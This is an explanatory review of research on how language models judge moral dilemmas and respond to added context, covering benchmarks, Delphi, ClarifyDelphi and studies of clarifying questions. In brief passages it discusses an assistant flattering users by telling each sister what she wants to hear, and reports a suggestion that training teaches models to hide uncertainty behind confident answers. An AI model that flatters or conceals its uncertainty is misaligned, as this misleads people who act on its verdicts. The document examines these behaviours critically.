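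*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) measured agreement with two utilitarian ideas: that we should care about everyone's welfare impartially, and that harming some people is acceptable if it benefits more. Most models strongly endorsed impartial concern and strongly rejected instrumental harm. This combination matched neither the views of the ordinary people sampled nor any particular moral theory, though larger models' answers were closer to people's. These models are now several generations old, but Sauter and Schirmer found a similar pattern in 2026. Closeness strongly shifted people's judgments when it brought a duty of care, but its effect on many models' judgments was weak or inconsistent.

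Impartial concern for strangers isn't obviously a fault. A consequentialist would approve of the same answers that would trouble a defender of special obligations, so a model isn't necessarily wrong just because its answers differ from the human average.

### Advising people who weigh loyalty differently

Suppose two sisters discover that their brother has padded an expense claim by $200, and each asks the same assistant whether to report him. Ana thinks family comes first, while Ruth thinks he should face the consequences.

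If the assistant tells both sisters to report their brother, it imposes one side of an open dispute on Ana. The whistleblower study warns against pushing models towards a single answer in such cases, because that could suppress their weighing of relationships, which is part of responsible moral reasoning. If the assistant agrees with each sister, it gives opposite advice on the same facts and helps neither of them think. Flattering people's loyalties would also be dangerous in graver cases. If the brother had beaten someone badly enough to break bones, both philosophical camps would give great weight to the victim, and the assistant should say so plainly to Ana as well.

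In the $200 case, the assistant can give both sisters the same account of what happened, who lost money, what might happen to their brother and whether either of them has a legal or professional duty to report. Its conclusion can then reflect each sister's view of loyalty, within limits that depend on who bears the consequences. Ana can choose to repay the money herself. But if her silence means that a colleague takes the blame, the assistant should point this out, because Ana's loyalty gives the colleague no reason to accept the blame.

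Both sisters could also talk to their brother first and press him to pay the money back and own up, as people close to a wrongdoer often do. They could still report him if he refused. The assistant might also suggest that Ana imagine someone else's brother had done it. This tends to make people less protective, so it can help test her view, but it would be unfair to treat whatever she thinks afterwards as the correct answer.

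If Ana asks what most people would do, the assistant can say that many would keep quiet, as long as it presents this as a prediction and not as advice. It shouldn't use her nationality to guess how much loyalty matters to her. Eriksson and colleagues found that models match the differences between countries only weakly, and even an accurate national average might not describe Ana, whose sister disagrees with her.

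## How one added detail changes a verdict

Ana and Ruth might both change their minds about their brother if they learned one more fact, such as that he had already repaid the $200 or that a colleague had taken the blame. Researchers test how language models handle such facts in two main ways. They show a model a judgment and a new detail and ask whether the detail strengthens or weakens the judgment, or they ask for the model's own verdict with and without the detail and compare the answers.

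### Which way a detail pushes

Rudinger and colleagues, who defined strengtheners and weakeners, built a test around them in 2020. They took sentences from three existing collections: SNLI (descriptions of scenes paired with conclusions about them), ATOMIC (everyday events and their likely effects) and Social Chemistry 101. Crowd workers wrote new details, and a model had to classify each one as a strengthener or a weakener. Suppose a woman throws a ball down a bowling alley and the conclusion is that she is getting a strike. The detail that the ball falls in the gutter first is a weakener. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) includes an example about a norm, in which it is okay to cancel a job interview, but less so if you are too lazy to get out of bed.

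The test has only two answers, so a model cannot label a detail as irrelevant, such as the interview being on a Tuesday. Crowd workers could mark a strengthener or weakener as impossible to write, but the 2020 experiments left those cases out, according to the dataset's page, *Defeasible-NLI*. The test therefore provides little information about judgments that no detail would shift.

Rules with exceptions are a harder case. Most people object to cutting in line, but many would let someone through who has already been served and only needs a fork. Getting the fork takes a second, so the others lose almost none of the time that the rule protects. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) studied how language models handle exceptions to rules like this one. Sauter and Schirmer cite it as evidence that models fail to apply rules flexibly in new contexts, though the models it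 studied are now four years old.

### How to collect a million details

Kavel Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, had models write the details instead of judging them. (A different Rao led the etiquette study NormAd.) In their collection, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge. It is also less acceptable in a field of dry grass, and the reason given is that the fire may burn out of control.

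One objection to NormBank is that it forces circumstances into fixed categories such as setting and role. A free-form sentence can describe someone camping in a field of dry grass, where the camping makes lighting a fire more acceptable and the dry grass makes it less acceptable.

They built the collection in a loop:

1. They took 60,000 acts from Social Chemistry 101 and asked GPT-3 for details that make each act more acceptable, details that make it less acceptable, and a reason for each. This produced 212,000 details.
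2. Crowd workers judged the quality of about 20,000 GPT-3 details, three workers to each. The researchers trained a small model, the *critic*, to imitate these judgments, and kept only the 85,000 details that it accepted.
3. They trained Flan-T5, a model with 3 billion parameters, on the accepted details. Given an act and a direction, it learned to write a detail and a reason.
4. This model wrote ten details per direction for new acts. The critic filtered them, and a second program looked for pairs in which each detail implied the other and kept only one of the two. The researchers trained the model further on the 434,000 details that remained, then repeated the whole step and trained it on 466,000.
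5. The improved model wrote details for 94,000 acts. The researchers added the earlier training sets and filtered again with a much stricter critic.

The result was 578,000 details and the same number of reasons for 115,000 acts, or about five details per act. The published total of 1.2 million counts details and reasons separately. When people checked a sample of 1,000, they accepted 85.9% of the details and 98.5% of the reasons.

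The loop improved the model, but less than the critic's scores suggest. The table shows the share of each model's details that the critic and people accepted.

| Model | Details it was trained on | Accepted by the critic | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | – | 53% | 56% |
| After step 3 | 85,000 | 68% | 54% |
| After step 4, first round | 434,000 | 75% | 60% |
| After step 4, second round | 466,000 | 79% | 62% |
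| Final model, trained on the full collection | 578,000 | 86% | 71% |

From GPT-3 to the final model, the critic's score rose by 33 points and people's by 15. The largest disagreement came when the researchers first trained Flan-T5 on details the critic had chosen, which raised the critic's score by 15 points and lowered people's by 2. A model trained on the critic's selections learns the critic's mistakes as well as its good judgments, so the critic scores that model too leniently. The final model also beat GPT-4, by 86% to 77%, but only the critic scored that comparison.

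Like the 2020 test, the collection contains only details meant to shift a judgment, so a model trained on it gets no practice in leaving a verdict unchanged.

### The size of the shift

Sauter and Schirmer's dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, measures how much an added detail changes a model's own verdict. They started from 680 hard dilemmas in MoralChoice, a 2023 collection based on ten moral rules such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". They kept the 544 in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two options breaks the rule. GPT-4o wrote versions of these with an added detail, and 302 base dilemmas remained after the researchers checked the versions by hand. The table describes the versions of one dilemma, in which the options are always to kill a gang's leader or to refuse.

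| Version | Situation | Dilemmas with this version |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader | 302 |
| Consequences | Killing him could also prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 269 |
| Emotion | A recording carries the hostages' terrified screams and pleas for help | 138 |
| Relationship | The hostages are your family | 178 |

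They put each version to 22 models 60 times, using three wordings of the question, two orders of the options and ten repetitions. The probability of breaking the rule is the average share of answers that choose the rule-breaking option. The measure, which they call the contextual preference shift, is

$$\text{shift} = p(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{with the detail}) - p(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{without it}).$$

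Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 15 of 60 answers when the hostages are strangers and in 21 of 60 when they are family. The shift is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. The researchers calculated the shift for people the same way, using the share who chose to break the rule. Over 20 dilemmas, that share averaged 0.568 without a detail and 0.69 with a relationship detail, a shift of 0.122.

In the base dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule. The added details moved nearly all of them towards breaking it, mostly by 0.05 to 0.15.

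| Average shift | Consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.083 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| 15 models with public weights | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| 7 models from OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.091 | 0.077 | 0.063 |

On average, models' verdicts shifted most with added details about consequences, and people's with details about relationships. Individual models differ, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those whose verdicts shifted more with details about emotion and relationships. The verdicts of GPT-5.1, one of the strongest models tested, shifted little with any of the three kinds of detail (0.053, 0.037 and 0.047). Switching on its step-by-step reasoning changed these figures by no more than 0.015.

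The order of the models' shifts may partly reflect how much text each detail added. The base dilemmas average 36 words. The relationship versions average 38, because they usually just replace a few words, such as "a group of hostages" with "your family". The consequences versions average 46 and the emotion versions 49. If extra text alone makes models more likely to favour breaking rules, it would inflate their shifts on consequences and emotion. Text length can't explain the human order, since people shifted most on the relationship versions, which added the least text.

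The survey shows that all three kinds of detail change people's verdicts, but it can't establish which changes them most, because the 95% intervals overlap almost completely. They run from 0.04 to 0.13 for consequences, 0.04 to 0.18 for emotion and 0.05 to 0.19 for relationships. The 132 participants were unpaid, 86% had a European background and 71% were under 35. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that telling participants to go with their gut feeling may have favoured emotion and family over calculating consequences.

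The 20 dilemmas also covered only four of the ten rules. This matters less, because the models' order is the same on those four rules alone. The models' shifts then average about 0.10 for consequences, 0.07 for emotion and 0.06 for relationships.

Some disagreements between models and people are larger than the averages suggest. In a dilemma about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, mentioning the harm a ban would prevent shifted people's answers moderately but completely reversed some models' answers, a shift of 1.0. In dilemmas about assisted death, a vivid description of a patient's agony changed people's answers but not most models'. The models' answers also hardly changed when the story contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that training models to follow instructions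 makes such orders hard to outweigh.

Each version adds only one detail, so these results can't show how several combine. The whistleblower study did vary closeness and severity together.

### Whether agreement on the base case carries over

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that whether a model agrees with people on the base dilemmas is largely separate from whether it reacts to added details as they do. They sorted each base verdict into breaking the rule, keeping it or undecided, and counted how often a model and the human majority fell into the same class. They then correlated the model's shifts with people's over the 20 dilemmas. OpenHermes-2.5, a small model, agreed with people on only 35% of base verdicts, but its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotion. GPT-4.1 agreed on 50%, and its correlation for consequences was −0.12.

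The full results are less clear than these striking cases. Across the 22 models, the average of each model's three correlations itself correlates with base agreement at about 0.6, so models that agree more with people on the base dilemmas tend to shift more like them. Some of this may be mechanical, because people who nearly all choose to break a rule at the start have little room to move further, and a model that shares their starting point has the same limit. In an appendix, the researchers call the two kinds of agreement only "partially decoupled", which fits the numbers better.

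The human shifts for single dilemmas are also very noisy. Each participant saw one of the four versions of a dilemma, so about 33 people answered each version. The difference between two shares based on 33 people has a standard error of about 0.12, which is as large as the average relationship shift. A model could react exactly as the public would and still correlate weakly with these 20 measurements. Only six of the 66 correlations are statistically distinguishable from zero. With a few hundred people per version, the comparison would show much more reliably which models shift like humans.

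Sauter and Schirmer also argue that a model's tendency to keep rules doesn't affect how far a detail moves it. They fitted a line predicting each model's average with the detail from its average without it. A slope of 1 would mean that every model shifts equally. The slopes were 1.07 for consequences, 0.87 for emotion and 0.89 for relationships. All three intervals include 1, but they also include noticeably lower values. The fitted line for emotion predicts a shift of 8 percentage points for a model that breaks the rule 30% of the time without the detail, and 5.5 points for one that breaks it 50% of the time. Twenty-two models are too few to rule out a difference of that size.

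### Turning the sensitivity up and down

Developers may want different amounts of sensitivity in different products. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal assistant should stick to the rules, whereas a personal assistant might need to consider a user's relationships. They tried to adjust this sensitivity with *activation steering*, which changes the numbers a model computes internally while it reads and answers.

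They used one model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each dilemma, they recorded the internal state $h$ at one layer after the model had read the question, once with the detail and once without. The difference between the two should reflect the detail, since the rest of the story is the same. They averaged the differences over about 106 dilemmas:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}})}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

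The weight $w_i$ is the model's shift on dilemma $i$, or zero if the detail made it less willing to break the rule. When the model reads a new dilemma, the researchers add $\alpha s$ to its internal state and rescale the result to the state's original length. A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the effect of the detail, and a negative one weaken it.

On 32 held-out dilemmas, each unit of $\alpha$ changed the shift by 0.022 for consequences, 0.026 for emotion and 0.017 for relationships. Based on the fitted lines, an $\alpha$ of about −4 would remove the effect of consequences, and −1 would remove the effect of emotion. Steering lowered scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 percentage points. At the strongest setting, it amplified the shifts more than an instruction in the prompt did, but the instruction was better at suppressing the effect of consequences.

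It is less certain that the researchers found a direction for *sensitivity*. When they steered the model on base dilemmas, which have no added detail, it also broke the rule more often. At $\alpha = 5$, the fitted increase was about 0.12 for consequences, 0.13 for emotion and 0.10 for relationships, more than the written details themselves had produced in this model. The weights favour dilemmas in which the model moved towards breaking the rule, so $s$ may partly be a general push towards rule-breaking. Applying the emotion direction to relationship dilemmas would help to test this. If it worked just as well there, its effect would not depend on the model detecting anything about emotions.

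### Learning which circumstances matter from people's ratings

Sauter and Schirmer chose three kinds of detail in advance, whereas Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, used people's ratings to group situations. They wrote 50 scenarios for each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. Each of 101 people, mostly Spanish or French, read 50 scenarios and blamed the person in each one, supported them or stayed neutral. The researchers' system, COMETH, then groups scenarios about the same act by how people's answers were split among these three options.

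One scenario is about a farmer who shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. About 18% of raters blamed him, 24% were neutral and 59% supported him. COMETH compares these shares with the averages of the groups it has already formed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. It puts the scenario in the closest group if the divergence is below 0.12 and otherwise starts a new one. The farmer's group has average shares of 8%, 33% and 59%, and the divergence is

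$$0.176 \ln\frac{0.176}{0.081} + 0.235 \ln\frac{0.235}{0.332} + 0.588 \ln\frac{0.588}{0.587} \approx 0.06.$$

COMETH also merges groups that have become similar. A "moral context" in this system is therefore a set of situations that people judge alike, regardless of what happens in them.

To handle scenarios without ratings, a language model then looks for features that the scenarios in a group share, such as an armed attacker or a rural barn. The system learns how strongly each feature indicates each group. For the farmer, the scores for the five groups were 1.02, 0.44, −0.27, 0.74 and −1.69, which convert to a probability of about 38% for the correct group and 28% for the next most likely.

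COMETH predicted the majority verdict about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when the researchers asked the same language models directly. The gap overstates how much the method adds, because COMETH had learned from human ratings of these acts and the models had not. The models also did about as well as random guessing among three answers, which makes them a weak baseline. A simple rule that always predicts the most common verdict for each act would be a more informative baseline. The three models had public weights, and two were small.

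COMETH's main advantage is that a person can inspect its reasons. For euthanasia, the feature "explicit consent only" was weighted towards the group that people supported, and a doctor could dispute that weight. However, a new act needs its own ratings, and Morlat and colleagues note that COMETH works best when scenarios have a consistent sentence structure. Only about 17 people rated each scenario, so replacing two or three of them could move it into another group.

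### Details that should change nothing

A detail can also change a verdict when it shouldn't. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 60 pleasant, neutral and unpleasant distractions, half short stories and half images. A story might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They put each story before a moral question, using the word "Later" to mark a gap in time. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these could reasonably excuse someone from a duty.

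The models tested were GPT-4.1 and three small models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B). The questions came from MoralChoice, Norm Bank, and posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Norm Bank is a collection of everyday judgments used for Delphi and is unrelated to Ziems's NormBank.

Unpleasant stories generally made the models choose the moral option less often and judge other people more harshly. The largest effect was in clear-cut dilemmas, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, where Llama's probability of choosing the moral option fell by more than 30 percentage points on average. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones did not lower this probability by much more than 10 points in any model. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from having any story before the question, and even pleasant stories lowered the probability.

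Qwen's results are better evidence for an effect of mood. On Norm Bank, unpleasant stories raised its probability of answering "It's wrong" by over 20 points compared with no story and over 15 compared with a neutral one. GPT-4.1's answers changed less, and many of the changes weren't statistically significant. Images had much weaker effects, at most about 1.6 points on average.

Telling models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably reduce their effect, and in Gemma and Llama the effect grew. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it but didn't remove it. In one reasoning trace, Qwen considered that an earlier bad experience with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and used this to predict what the user would do. Qwen seems to have answered a question about what people do, when the researchers wanted to know what is right. This misreading is reasonable to the extent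 that the prompt addresses the model as "you" and asks which action it takes.

Shaw and colleagues also accept that whether a detail is morally irrelevant is a matter of judgment. A foul smell does not excuse ignoring an injured person, but someone might think a miserable morning excuses a short temper.

### Telling sensitivity from instability

Most shifts in Contextual MoralChoice are between 0.05 and 0.15, but an irrelevant story moved one small model by more than 0.30 on dilemmas from the same original collection. Although the models and dilemmas differ, the comparison shows that a shift after a relevant detail isn't enough to establish that the model responded to what the detail means.

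A model's answers can change because of wording alone. Srikanth and colleagues measured this by having people rewrite details without changing their effect on the judgment. "You lack the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed" is an acceptable rewording of the laziness excuse. "You're feeling sick and can't make yourself rise from bed" is not, because illness is a good reason to cancel. Their measure of consistency is the probability that a model is right on both or wrong on both of two rewordings. If $\theta$ is the share of a problem's rewordings that the model gets right, then

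$$P_C = \mathbb{E}\left[\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2\right].$$

Two models can both be right 80% of the time and have very different values of $P_C$. If one gets every rewording right for 80% of the problems and every rewording wrong for the rest, its $P_C$ is 1. If the other gets 80% of the rewordings right for every problem, its $P_C$ is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and all its errors are due to wording. None of the tested models was both highly accurate and highly consistent.

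Sauter and Schirmer guarded against this by averaging over question wordings and the order of the options. They also checked whether a model had been undecided beforehand, since a verdict near 50% flips easily. Models that were often undecided did flip more, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were rarely undecided and still reversed many verdicts, so indecision doesn't explain their shifts. A firm model could still be reacting to the added length, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no control with irrelevant details.

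Their details also all favour breaking the rule, so a model that became more willing to break rules whenever a story got longer would look sensitive to all three kinds of detail. The invented results below for the hostage dilemma show how a few more versions would reveal that the model was responding to length.

| Version | Probability of killing the leader | Change from base | What a sensible model would do |
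|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.25 | – | – |
| Base, reworded | 0.26 | +0.01 | Stay about the same |
| The kidnapping took place on a Tuesday | 0.33 | +0.08 | Stay about the same |
| The hostages are your family | 0.35 | +0.10 | Probably rise |
| The gang will kill other captives if he dies | 0.31 | +0.06 | Fall |

The published method would report a relationship shift of 0.10, but only 0.02 remains after subtracting the effect of the irrelevant detail. The model's verdict also moves the wrong way when a detail counts against the killing. A sensitive model's verdict would not change with the rewording or the Tuesday detail, and would move in opposite directions for the last two changes.

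These checks show whether a model responds to the meaning of a detail, but not how far its verdict should move. The shifts in people's verdicts are a natural but imperfect guide. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the noise of a lawnmower made people less helpful, an effect nobody would want a model to copy. Sauter and Schirmer warn that training models to shift as people do for their relatives could reproduce favouritism. How far "your family" should move a verdict depends on how much partiality is justified, which is disputed. Irrelevant details, such as the day of the week, are an easier place to start, because people can agree without settling any moral theory that these should never move a verdict.

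In all these tests, the researchers supply the detail. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it's all right to light a fire may not mention the dry grass, and the model would have to ask about it.

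## Asking a question before giving a verdict

Someone who asks whether it was wrong to lie to a friend may have lied to hide a surprise party or to sell him a car with bad brakes. A scenario that leaves out a detail the verdict depends on is *underspecified*. A person or model judging it can assume the usual case, ask for the missing detail, or say what the verdict would be in each case. Delphi, a 2021 model, could only assume the usual case. It rated heavy breathing inappropriate when the scenario didn't mention a running track.

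### A verdict on every phrase

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained Delphi on Norm Bank, 1.7 million everyday judgments compiled from collections such as Social Chemistry 101. For any phrase, Delphi returned a class (bad, discretionary or good) and a short comment such as "it's rude". "Discretionary" meant that the choice was up to the person, as with taking milk in coffee. Delphi had no class for cases where the verdict depended on facts it lacked.

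Delphi responded to details that users typed in. It rated killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child OK, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On Norm Bank examples held back from training, its verdicts were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. But the public demonstration received over four million queries, many of them bare phrases, and Delphi judged those too. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, its verdict on "being adopted" was "It's okay". The Carnegie Council, an American ethics organisation, lists its verdicts on spending money on Christmas presents for one's children. Delphi called $15 reasonable, accepted $15,000 and $15 million, and called $15 billion wasteful. Most people would ask what the parents earn before approving of $15,000.

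Delphi still made some errors when the user supplied the decisive detail. It kept its default verdict, "it's normal", for eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean. It also changed its verdict when nothing important had changed, rating drum practice okay at 12:15 pm and rude at 12:30 pm. Errors like these limit how much Delphi could gain from asking questions, because a question helps only if the model can use the answer.

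### The objection and the reply

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object that Delphi gets no context beyond the phrase it judges, and that phrases are often ambiguous. In one of Delphi's published examples, "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the cheeseburger may be the weapon or something the victim has. "Should I do my homework?" may be about what the speaker wants, what serves the speaker's goals or what the rules require, and they count only the last of these as an ethical question. They also cite research in which people resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper, so even a long description may omit something that affects people's verdicts.

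Their larger objection is to the verdict itself. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive because it learned from what people think. Talat and colleagues answer that a program that applies those opinions to a new act and returns "it's wrong" is telling people how to behave, whatever its makers intend. Averaging many guesses works for an ox's weight, which is a measurable fact, but an average moral opinion can be wrong. They think moral views develop through argument, and a user can't argue with Delphi. The crowd workers whose opinions it learned from never saw the user's case, and Delphi can't take responsibility for its verdict.

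In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports what people in many countries believe without endorsing those beliefs. Treating Delphi's output as binding would take a further argument, which they don't offer, and they say nobody should use Delphi for moral advice. Talat and colleagues had also argued that a model can't draw a coherent ethics from conflicting judgments. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers usually start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles.

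The reply about conflicting judgments is good, but the comparison with a survey is weaker. A survey report gives the population, the question and the percentages, while Delphi printed "It's wrong". Warnings against using Delphi for advice may also have little effect. The journal paper on Delphi, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), itself notes that millions of people already rely on AI systems such as chatbots when making decisions. The reply also doesn't address the missing context. Even a perfect report of what most people think about "lying to a friend" gives only their default judgment, which may not apply if the user is planning a surprise party.

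### How ClarifyDelphi learned to ask

Some of Delphi's researchers took up the point about context. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, built a system that shows the user Delphi's first verdict together with a question. They wanted questions whose answers could be either strengtheners or weakeners of that verdict. Training works as follows, with "lying to a friend" as the base situation and invented answers:

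1. A question model proposes a question, such as "Why did you lie?"
2. An answer model imagines one answer that weakens the default judgment ("to save his life") and one that strengthens it ("to get money out of him").
3. A third program discards answers that contradict the situation or merely repeat it.
4. Another model merges the situation with each answer, giving "lying to a friend to save his life" and "lying to a friend to get money out of him".
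5. Delphi gives each merged phrase a probability of being bad, OK or good.
6. The question earns a reward that grows with the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and reinforcement learning makes high-reward questions more likely.

Crowd workers wrote the starting examples for the question model. They imagined that a colleague had come to them for advice, and wrote the question they would ask in return. One example in the instructions was "I married my sister's friend", for which "What does your sister think about this?" is a good question because she may be happy or very upset. For each of 6,425 situations, five workers each wrote a question, and at least two of them wrote exactly the same one in only 10% of situations. For "tipping people decently", three asked about the quality of the service and another asked whether the person could afford to tip.

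To train the answer model, the researchers had GPT-3 turn existing statements that strengthen or weaken a norm into questions. For example, the norm that your children should be your first priority is stronger if they are toddlers and weaker if they are adults, and the question "What are your kids' ages?" covers both cases.

After training, the system writes a question without first generating possible answers. It adds the user's answer to the description of the act, Delphi judges again, and the system can ask another question. When a user admitted "stealing money from your parents", the system asked how. The user replied that the money came from the parents' wallet, and the system asked how much. Pyatkin and colleagues allow three rounds, because after that the merged descriptions start to get worse and the questions become repetitive.

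### Scoring two questions about a lie

Let $P_w$ be Delphi's probabilities after the weakening answer, $P_s$ its probabilities after the strengthening answer, and $M$ the average of the two. The reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{reward} = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(P_w) + H(P_s)\big], \qquad H(P) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j .$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures how uncertain a verdict is. The divergence, measured in bits, is 0 if both answers lead to the same probabilities and 1 if they lead to opposite verdicts with certainty.

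Suppose there are two possible verdicts, "wrong" and "not wrong", and each question has two equally likely answers. For "Why did you lie?", one answer gives a 90% chance of "wrong" and the other gives 10%. The average is 50%, so $H(M) = 1$ bit. The entropy after either answer is 0.469 bits, so the reward is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. For "When did you lie?", the answers give 90% and 80%. The average is 85%, which has an entropy of 0.610 bits, and the entropy after an answer averages 0.595 bits. The reward is therefore about 0.014 bits, so training favours asking "Why did you lie?"

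The formula treats the two answers as equally likely, but they seldom are. If only one liar in 20 was saving a friend's life, weighting the answers by how likely they are would cut the score for "why?" from 0.531 to 0.115. The answer model has to produce a weakener, however far-fetched, so a question can get a high reward for an excuse that almost nobody has.

The formula also rewards a change in probability whether or not the verdict changes. Answers that put the probability of "wrong" at 90% and 60% score 0.091, although the verdict stays the same. Answers that put it at 55% and 45% reverse the verdict but score 0.007. The low score seems fair, because someone who moves from 55% to 45% was in doubt before and still is.

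### Testing the questions on people

Because good questions differ so much, Pyatkin and colleagues had people rate their system's questions for 500 new situations instead of checking whether they matched the crowd workers' questions. They first dropped any question that at least two raters found irrelevant or uninformative. For each remaining question, each rater judged the situation, then said whether they could think of an answer that would change their mind and one that would make them more certain. The last column of the table gives the share of imagined answers that reversed Delphi's verdict.

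| How the system chose its question | Could change a rater's mind | Could make a rater more certain | Could do both | Reversed Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 25% |
| Always a "why" question | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Best of 14 candidates, by Delphi's divergence | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 33% |
| The question model before reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 21% |

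The reward raised the score for doing both from 0.34 to 0.44, but always asking "why" came within seven points. With about 500 questions per system, the difference between two such shares has a standard error of roughly three points, so the advantage is probably real but fairly small. People often excuse or condemn an act because of its motive, which a "why" question usually brings out.

Even with ClarifyDelphi's questions, raters could not imagine changing their minds more than half the time. Some acts are beyond excuse, so no system could score 1. The crowd workers' instructions gave "trying to poison your child" as an example. Other questions were poor. For "smoking in one's own home", the system asked "What are the risks?", which is a request for general knowledge. Asking whether children live there would have been more useful.

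The third row shows the danger of relying on Delphi as the judge. Picking the candidate with the largest divergence reversed Delphi's verdict most often, but raters were less often able to imagine a change of mind than with ClarifyDelphi's questions. Selecting whatever shifts Delphi's judgments most will also select cases where they shift for bad reasons, as with the drums. Pyatkin and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on Delphi's probabilities could spread its errors.

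### What chatbots do when nobody tells them to ask

Current chatbots can ask questions without the second system that Delphi needed. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) examines how chatbots respond to requests for a verdict. In its example, Jason wore a dirty T-shirt to his nephew's birthday party, had a fight with his sister-in-law about it, and wants to know whether he was in the wrong. Ayad and Mitra had GPT-4.1 Mini write 690 requests of this kind and sent them to four models.

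None of the four models ever refused, but they didn't always give a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash said who was wrong in about 65% of its replies, while GPT-4.1 Mini and two Llama models more often discussed the conflict without an explicit judgment. Ayad and Mitra were studying whether replies encourage people to treat a chatbot as human, so they sorted replies into explicit verdicts, insights without a verdict, and refusals. A reply that asked Jason what the invitation said would have had no category of its own, so the study can't show how often the models asked questions.

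The explicit verdicts are also more questionable than they would be in clear cases. Ayad and Mitra modelled the requests on Reddit posts that had divided readers, with no verdict receiving more than 60% of the votes. A model that answers such a request firmly is often taking one side of a real disagreement, based on only one party's account.

Many tests don't let models ask questions. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Models must agree or disagree that he should rob it before they write any reasoning. A friend would first ask whether the hospital offers a payment plan. Forcing an immediate choice is defensible in a study of how wording affects a model's stance, but it can't show whether the model would have noticed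 the missing information.

The Reddit forum has a verdict, "INFO", for posts that leave out details needed for a judgment. When Shaw and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant stories, they kept "INFO" among the allowed answers for posts from the forum. For Norm Bank questions, the models could answer only "good", "wrong" or "acceptable".

The best evidence on how rarely models ask for clarification comes from factual questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from an existing collection. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. But when the same models had to answer the questions, they typically answered more than 95% of them. The Claude models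 asked for clarification most often, but in only about 5% of ambiguous cases. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards helpful-looking answers and so teaches models to hide their uncertainty. But part of the gap may arise because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that labelled 70% of all questions ambiguous without reading them would "recognise" 70% of the ambiguous ones, so the recognition scores may overstate how well the models detect ambiguity. The models were also fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. They had been asked for an answer, and a person asked a quiz question would also usually guess which film was meant.

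A wrong guess about Annie is easy to correct, but Jason may act on a verdict based on a wrong guess about his family. None of these studies measures how often a model asks for a missing fact before judging someone's conduct, so they don't show whether models ask more often about moral cases.

### Whether models can say what is missing

A model that gives a verdict without asking a question may still be able to identify the information it needs. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave six models and a group of lay people 12 moral cases from published work. Each respondent had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and name any further information worth seeking. Other people then compared the responses in pairs.

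DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than the lay people at naming further information, but only slightly. The largest advantage, DeepSeek's, was an estimated 0.22 in log-odds, which means that judges would prefer its response to the lay one about 55% of the time. The comparison favored the lay group, though, because the researchers used only the best of the four to six human responses to each case.

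Published cases may appear in the models' training text, and their writers have already removed most irrelevant details. For a second experiment, the researchers therefore prepared 12 new cases that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones and used fewer morally loaded words. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash still beat lay people at naming missing information. Three models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did worse than lay people at picking out the relevant features. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the five tasks, which suggests that the judges could not recognise expertise or that these cases didn't require it.

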